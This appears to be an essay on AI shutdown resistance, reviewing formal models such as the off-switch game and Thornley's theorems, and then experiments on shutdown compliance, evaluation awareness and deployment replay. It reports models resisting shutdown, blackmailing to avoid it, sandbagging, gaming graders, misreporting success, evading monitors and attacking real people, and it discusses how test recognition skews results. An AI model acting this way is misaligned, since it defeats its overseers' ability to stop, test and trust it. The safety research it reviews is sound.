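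Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore waits, although it is 90% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

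If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The paper itself assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and sets the probability that the person allows the action at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. In this example, waiting is no longer the better choice once β reaches about 7.5. At that point, the person stops about 21% of good actions and allows about 6% of harmful ones.

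The robot also tolerates fewer human errors when it is more confident that the action is good. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the person errs less than 2% of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it bypasses the person if there is any chance of a mistake. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot very uncertain, because it then achieves less. In the paper's simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

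Waiting also depends on the person's choice being informative. If the person switches the robot off at random with probability r, waiting is worth 7(1 − r), which is less than 7. The operator in the stop-control table behaves this way, which is one reason the agent there resists.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The result for a rational person assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they are wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person wants from what the person does.)

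In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is still uncertain, but it considers both possible values better than the safe action or shutdown, so no instruction can give it a reason to stop. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the result is −50, which lowers the person's average outcome by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they tell the robot to do.

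Building in a rule that the robot always obeys a shutdown instruction raises the average to 0.9. However, the faulty version will avoid situations in which the rule applies if it can gain by doing so. Carey also describes a case in which the robot itself cannot tell shutting down from some other action and treats the two as one. It predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes a test of whether it understands the person, but then performs the wrong action every time.

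### Agents with ordinary preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, models an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The model does not assume that the agent is trying to help anyone. Thornley proves that under six conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will make a press less likely, and an agent that prefers to be off will make one more likely. Among other things, the agent must plan at least one step ahead and must not care whether it has interfered with the button, except for the effects of doing so.

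An agent with no preference about the outcome could leave the button alone, but Thornley argues that useful agents will often have a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent is indifferent in at most 6 and has a preference in at least 30. This argument relies on the earlier assumption of complete preferences, which means that an agent can rank any two options, with ties allowed.

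Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time or other resources, but a patient agent may be willing to use them. Suppose an agent prefers scoring 5 today and 5 tomorrow to scoring 5 today and then being shut down. If it is patient enough to prefer 3 today and 8 tomorrow to 5 on both days, it also prefers 3 today and 8 tomorrow to scoring 5 today and then being shut down. It would therefore give up 2 points today to score 8 tomorrow instead of being shut down. Thornley proves that more patient agents will make larger sacrifices, and patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

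In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found in the street, yet drop it when its owner says so. An agent that respects people's wishes could similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once somebody asks. Such an agent cares about whether it has interfered with the button, so it does not meet Thornley's conditions. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough. That depends on what training produces, so it cannot be derived from the theorem.

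Thornley is exploring a different solution, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. *The Veto Variable* notes that such an agent's preferences are incomplete. Thorstad points out a drawback: in small grids, agents trained this way choose at random between a short and a long run, even if they could achieve far more in the long one.

### Why the models disagree

These models and the power-seeking theorems give different predictions about what an agent will do if an operator sends it a stop request while it is working.

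| Model | What the agent wants | What it learns from the request | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-control table | To finish the task | Nothing about the value of the task | It disables the control |
| Power-seeking theorems | A goal picked without regard to its content | Nothing | If patient, it usually avoids ending up shut down |
| Off-switch game | Whatever is best for the person | That continuing is probably harmful | It stops, unless the person errs too often |
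| Carey's example | What it wrongly believes is best for the person | Nothing that could change its choice | It continues |
| Thornley's theorems | Anything, with complete preferences | Nothing about the person's wishes | It interferes if it prefers either outcome |

The disagreement comes from these assumptions, not from incompatible mathematics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that the shutdown problem is a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. A developer who knows nothing about an agent's goals or beliefs could therefore pick a model to support either prediction, so experiments are especially useful here.

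### Palisade's tests and the reply from Google DeepMind

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research asked thirteen language models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

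Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stating that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished left Grok 4's rate at 67%. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's, so the rates are not comparable. Each row below is based on 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

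| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs in each of the last three conditions. When Gemini did not comply with the instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress, and it often raised the possibility that the message was part of a puzzle. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

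Palisade mostly agrees. Its researchers say they never claimed that the models wanted to survive, and ScienceAlert reports that they consider a drive to complete the task more likely. But they do not think ambiguous instructions fully explain the resistance. Some models still resisted after the researchers made explicit that allowing shutdown took priority, and resistance increased when they moved the instruction from the user's prompt to the developer's, which models are supposed to treat as more authoritative. Google DeepMind's team found that Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than the team's own wording in its version of the test. In a small replication, BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow shutdown.

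Readers of Google DeepMind's post raised the more basic objection that a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is following the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. They added that a clear instruction may work only because the model has an even stronger goal of obeying. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can override it with another line in the prompt, but they could not rely on this if the model had the same goal in every context.

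I think the objection holds for the formal models, since none of them requires the agent to want to survive. The reply is right about how hard the behavior is to prevent in practice.

### Newer models in ordinary tasks

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) reports the largest set of results so far, from 63,000 tests of seven models on two benchmarks of software tasks and a collection of real developers' conversations. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developers' conversations.

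The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without any way for the model to verify who had sent the request. In a third test, they planted a false request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore such a request. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not comply, verification available | Did not comply, no verification | Stopped for a planted request |
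|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Taken together, the columns suggest that Fable 5 mainly doubted unverified requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. The middle column alone would make Fable 5 seem much more resistant to shutdown than Gemini. Qwen's doubts are harder to interpret because it often called requests suspicious but rarely used the available check.

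Models also failed to stop for reasons other than doubt about the request. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified the request, and the most common stated reason was that the task took priority. Some models misunderstood the request. When a message said that the token budget was nearly used up and told the model to stop, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry.

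The tests record only whether a model accepts a shutdown request that has arrived, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. They also cover only goals given in the prompt, and a model might behave differently when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

### Why a matching outcome is weak evidence

A model might resist shutdown because it wants to finish the task, because it is unsure which instruction has priority, or because it wants to keep running. If all three explanations predict resistance equally well, observing resistance does not favor any of them over the others.

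Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and the model always complies once the task is finished. If this result has a probability of 0.95 under each of the first two explanations and 0.2 under the wish to keep running, the probability of that wish falls from 33% to about 10%. The other two remain equally likely, at about 45% each, so separating them requires a different test.

This table shows how resistance should change under each explanation, with doubt about the sender added as a fourth:

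| Change to the test | Wants to finish the task | Unsure about priority | Wants to keep running | Doubts the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown has priority | Falls if obeying matters more | Falls | Falls if obeying matters more | Little change |
| Ask only after the task is finished | Falls | Falls | Little change | May fall |
| Say that shutdown is permanent | Little change | Little change | Rises | Little change |
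| Make the task more important | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Let the model verify the request | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Clarifying the instructions produced the most striking result in Google DeepMind's experiment, but that result does little to distinguish between the first three explanations. Asking for shutdown after the task does more to distinguish them. Telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced could also have helped, but the researchers tried this only with the clarified instructions, when a strong tendency to obey could hide a weak wish to keep running. Such a wish would be easier to detect in the condition where Gemini complied 84% of the time. With 1,000 runs each with and without this warning, a rise in resistance from 16% to 20% would be more than two standard errors.

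Experiments that make the task more important would help settle the dispute over ambiguity. If a model weighs its task against its instructions, resistance to shutdown should return when the task matters enough, however clear the instructions are. Palisade found that making the math problems harder had almost no effect, but this may not have made them more important.

Changing one thing in a prompt often changes others. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which models learned that a high arithmetic score would prevent their deployment. o3 deliberately scored low in 31.6% of runs, which looked like self-preservation. The rate fell to 0% after the researchers clarified what the user wanted. But their changes also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, so those consequences may simply have influenced the model less.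 In a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the researchers describe this as a general problem with such changes, and they are less confident about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

### What the experiments imply for each model

**The stop-control table** does fairly well when no instruction gives shutdown priority. It correctly predicts that an unfinished task can lead to resistance without any wish to survive, and that the resistance disappears when the task is over. *ShutdownMod* also supports this explanation. Of its six messages, the one saying that the task had been cancelled led to the fewest failures in all three sets of tasks, even though it was the only one that did not tell the model to stop. But the table gives compliance no value, and the effect of clear instructions shows that compliance has a lot of weight in most of these models' choices.

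The experiments confirm some of the behavior that the power-seeking theorems predict, but not the theorems' explanation for it. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually still benefit from staying on after finishing some math problems. The three models that Google DeepMind tested complied with shutdown every time at that point, which suggests that they were not acting on such a goal, unless a tendency to obey outweighed it.

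Most models in *ShutdownMod* stopped in nearly every test, as the off-switch game predicts. They may have inferred that continuing would be harmful, or they may have learned to follow instructions. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model how often the operator stops good work by mistake. A robot like the one in the game should comply less often as these mistakes become more common, while a model that only follows instructions should comply just as often. In *ShutdownMod*, models could check who had sent a request, but not how good that person's judgment was.

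Carey's general point fits Kimi's misreading of the budget warning, since a request cannot work as intended if the agent misunderstands it. These experiments provide no evidence of the specific fault in Carey's example, a reversed sign in the agent's reward function.

Thornley's theorems are the hardest to test because they link preferences to actions, and the experiments record only actions. If we infer from resistance that a model prefers to stay on, and from compliance that it does not, the theorems fit any result. Similarly, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether a small model chooses to continue or stop, and notes that choosing to continue does not show that the model has self-preservation as an objective.

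A fairer test would measure preferences separately, for example by having the model choose between the results of short and long runs when there is no button. Researchers could then use those choices to predict when the model will interfere with a button. They could also vary how much the model loses by interfering, to see whether models that are more patient accept larger losses.

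## Test environments as evidence about deployment

A test environment is also a model of deployment. Researchers who build a gridworld, a simulated company or a sandbox choose its states, actions and time steps and leave out the rest of the world, as in the stop-control table. But they put a real agent in the environment, so they can observe its choices instead of assuming they are optimal. They still have to assume the agent would act similarly outside the test.

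### One prediction in four settings

The prediction that an agent with a task to finish will prevent its operator from switching it off is a theorem in the five-state table, but only for optimal agents that get no reward for complying.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a version for trained agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight problems on small boards. On one board, the agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal. In half of all episodes, a square in the corridor stops it on the way, but the agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button. The reward counts only progress to the goal, so a short detour to the button increases the agent's average reward. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures whether it leaves the button alone, as the designers want. The researchers tested two standard learning algorithms of the time, and neither solved the eight problems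 satisfactorily.

The gridworld adds learning, since the agent has to discover the button by trial and error. Its results are less general than the theorem because each covers only particular algorithms on a particular board. The tester still knows the exact reward and has a score, hidden from the agent, that defines good behavior.

In Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", language models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas in a simulated office, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. These agents can read, write and use tools, much like deployed ones. But nobody knows what goal such an agent is pursuing, and it may not take the situation at face value. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one of these tests, Claude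 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation could not apply to an agent trained only in a gridworld, because it has never read a story.

Records of real use avoid the doubt about whether a test environment is realistic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading a monitor, and about 2% severe cases of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the whole set. But researchers cannot rerun a real session with one detail changed, and they can study only the situations that come up, which rarely involve an operator trying to shut down an agent that could prevent it.

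The predicted behavior also differs between these sources. The theorem is about disabling a control, the office test is about blackmail, and the closest figure from real use is about evading monitors. Someone who cites all three as evidence for "shutdown resistance" assumes these behaviors have a common cause.

### Agents that recognize a test

Researchers can make a simulated workplace more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work inside an AI company and measured whether the models could tell the test from deployment. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release.

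AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let q be the share of runs in which an agent suspects a test, a its rate of misbehavior when it does, and b its rate when it does not. The test then measures

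qa + (1 − q)b

If the agent suspects a test in 96% of test runs (q = 0.96), the misbehavior rate measured in testing depends almost entirely on a, its rate when it suspects a test. Suppose the agent behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, the tester can rule out a misbehavior rate above 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. If suspicion does affect its behavior, only the 40 tests in which the agent suspected nothing provide evidence about b, its rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and they rule out only rates above 7.2%. If agents rarely suspect a test in deployment, their misbehavior rate there depends mostly on b.

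An agent can consider whether it is in a test without believing that it is, and even an agent that is sure may act as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used a model's internal activations to score how far it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which readers would need to correct the test results.

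*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. Some of this reasoning arises in ordinary training. Over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests.

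How much the model reasoned about being in a test also depended on how its score would affect its deployment. In one environment, researchers told it that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about being in a test over the course of training. There was no such increase when they told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment. A tester therefore cannot measure test recognition once and apply the figure to every test.

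A fall in such reasoning is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

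### Does recognition change behavior?

To find out whether behavior in tests predicts behavior in deployment, researchers have tried changing how much a model thinks about being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests. But a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to lead into misbehavior in real use, so the experiment may have changed more than the model's beliefs about testing.

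An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts agents to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative, but the difference between the versions is large. A correction for test awareness estimated on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

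Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across all of peralice's tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it then exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary programming benchmark, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The tempting tasks alone would have made Fable look much more honest than Opus.

Recognizing a test can make models look better than they are, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared agents' decisions in long test tasks, where the agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle, with similar decisions in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

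Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Their success rates rose substantially when they were told the correct purpose of the test and fell substantially when they were told an incorrect one. An agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence may continue despite a warning that would stop it in deployment.

This fits the earlier results on o3, which acted on what it believed its grader would reward. An agent's behavior apparently depends less on whether it recognizes a test than on what it thinks the test rewards. That makes test results harder to correct, because a tester can't assume that agents always behave better in tests, and so can't treat the measured rate of misbehavior as a minimum.

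### Training on the test

Once developers train on a test, its score becomes a proxy reward with the usual weaknesses. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with the office dilemmas. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept answers that rejected the unethical option. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these answers reduced its average misbehavior rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the values behind the choice reduced the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of those answers reduced it to about 1%.

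But this training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of situations unlike the test. Sonnet 4.5, a production model, showed a similar pattern. It had trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

Training on cases similar to the test also makes the test less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass it. A pass then raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of 4.75. If the training lets 90% of unsafe models pass, the factor falls to about 1.06. The developer's score improves, but the test now catches only 10% of unsafe models, down from 80%.

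Training on material unlike the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so the AI is never tempted and has no tools to misuse. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of the audit. The quality of the reasoning was essential. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

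Improving a model's performance on tests may be safer when the tests are based on deployment. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. The company reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in production. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and made other changes to training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training guided by the tests.

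### One agent and many

An otherwise realistic test can include too few agents. The designers of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack expected each agent to work alone, and testing agents one at a time would not have shown how they influence one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent cheats in 1% of tasks when it works alone, and a company runs groups of 50 that can see one another's work. The chance that at least one agent in a group cheats on its own is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If 90% of the others then copy it, about 36% of agents cheat on average across all groups. Cheating may spread less in real groups, since not every agent sees every other and graders reject some cheats. Even so, the 1% figure would be correct for agents working alone but nearly useless for predicting how often they cheat in groups. A million more tests of single agents would make that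 figure more precise without improving the prediction.

Formally, each agent's state includes the other agents' behavior, so a single-agent test covers only states in which no other agents are present.

### Replaying real use

The most direct way to bring a test closer to deployment is to build it from deployment data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast of how often it would occur after the new model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

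Replay largely removed the signs of a test. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Many of the errors on real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers checked their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against its behavior after release. They compared these forecasts with predictions from prompts that had caused trouble before, and with the assumption that every rate would stay the same.

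| Check | Replay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, where a rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts |
| Closer estimate of the GPT-5.4 rate, all comparable categories | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 for the difficult prompts |
| Closer estimate of the GPT-5.4 rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 for unchanged rates |

The first row, which covers several releases, is less impressive than it looks because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. The researchers first hypothesized, in their registered plan, that replay would be more accurate than assuming no change, but replay was no better on average over all 20 categories. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories, so "no change" was a strong baseline. Replay should be more useful when a new model differs more from its predecessor, but these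 results don't establish that.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removes the difference between old and new conversations, so any remaining error comes from differences between the replay system and the real one. Those differences caused the worst errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

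This is also some evidence about a problem with merged states, which is that data from an old agent reflect the situations that agent got into. Here the old model's conversations were a good enough substitute for the new model's, but the models were closely related and the replay covered only one reply at a time. An agent with new tools could get into situations that no earlier record contains.

Replays can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can sample more of the situations where a failure seems likely and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but they have to guess which situations those are.

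Outsiders generally cannot see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of cases, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Its predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large change, though the check covered only OpenAI's models and only chat.

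### Varying the realism

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

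A tester can find out whether realism affects a behavior by measuring it at several levels of realism. Suppose an agent ignores stop requests in 2% of runs when a judge recognizes every run as simulated, 2.1% when the judge recognizes three quarters of them, and 1.9% when the judge does no better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Moving to deployment would then probably change the rate little. If the rates are instead 2%, 5% and 9%, the agent behaves better in the less realistic tests, and its rate in deployment could be higher than 9%.

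The judge is the weak point in this method because an agent may detect something that the judge misses. Confirming that it doesn't would require comparing the agent's behavior in the test with its behavior in deployment, which is the extrapolator's circle again. This problem gets worse as the tested agents become more capable than the judges.

### Forecasts and untested differences

Writing down a forecast before release keeps developers from explaining away whatever happens. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rules and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, which led them to report that one hypothesis had failed. But the forecasts used an improvement to the replay system made after GPT-5.4's release, so although they were made without knowledge of the results, they came too late to influence that release.

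A forecast is also easier to use if researchers list which differences from deployment they tested and which they did not. For the stop-control agent, they might report that it complied in 990 of 1,000 replayed sessions, that more realistic tools made no difference, and that groups of up to 50 agents complied as often as single agents. They would also report that they had not tested tasks longer than a day or an agent with permission to edit its own monitoring. An operator who plans to give the agent that permission would then know that the 99% compliance rate does not cover that case.

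### What a contrived test can still establish

The main counterargument is that a test does not have to resemble deployment to show that a behavior is possible. If a model blackmails an engineer in a fictional office, it is capable of blackmail and does it in at least one set of circumstances. Anthropic describes its simulated case studies as concrete anchor points for otherwise abstract threats. Once an agent has altered records or hidden a code change in a simulation, developers know to look for that behavior and can build safeguards against it.

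A model's belief that its situation is simulated does not always excuse its bad behavior. AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. In replications of that test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

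The separation between test and deployment can also fail. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, a configuration error connected Claude to the internet. An agent that attacks anything it believes is simulated is dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

The argument works only when a test finds misbehavior. A thousand runs without misbehavior in the same office scenario are weak evidence about other settings, particularly if the model responds to signs that it is being tested or has trained on similar scenarios. A single case of blackmail also doesn't show how often blackmail would occur in deployment, because the designers chose the circumstances to bring it out.

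An agent may also be able to do something in a test that it can't do in deployment, because deployment lacks something the action requires. An agent can blackmail an engineer in a simulated office only if it has access to compromising information and a way to send a message. An operator can check whether the deployed agent has both and, if so, remove one without knowing how often the agent would use them for blackmail.
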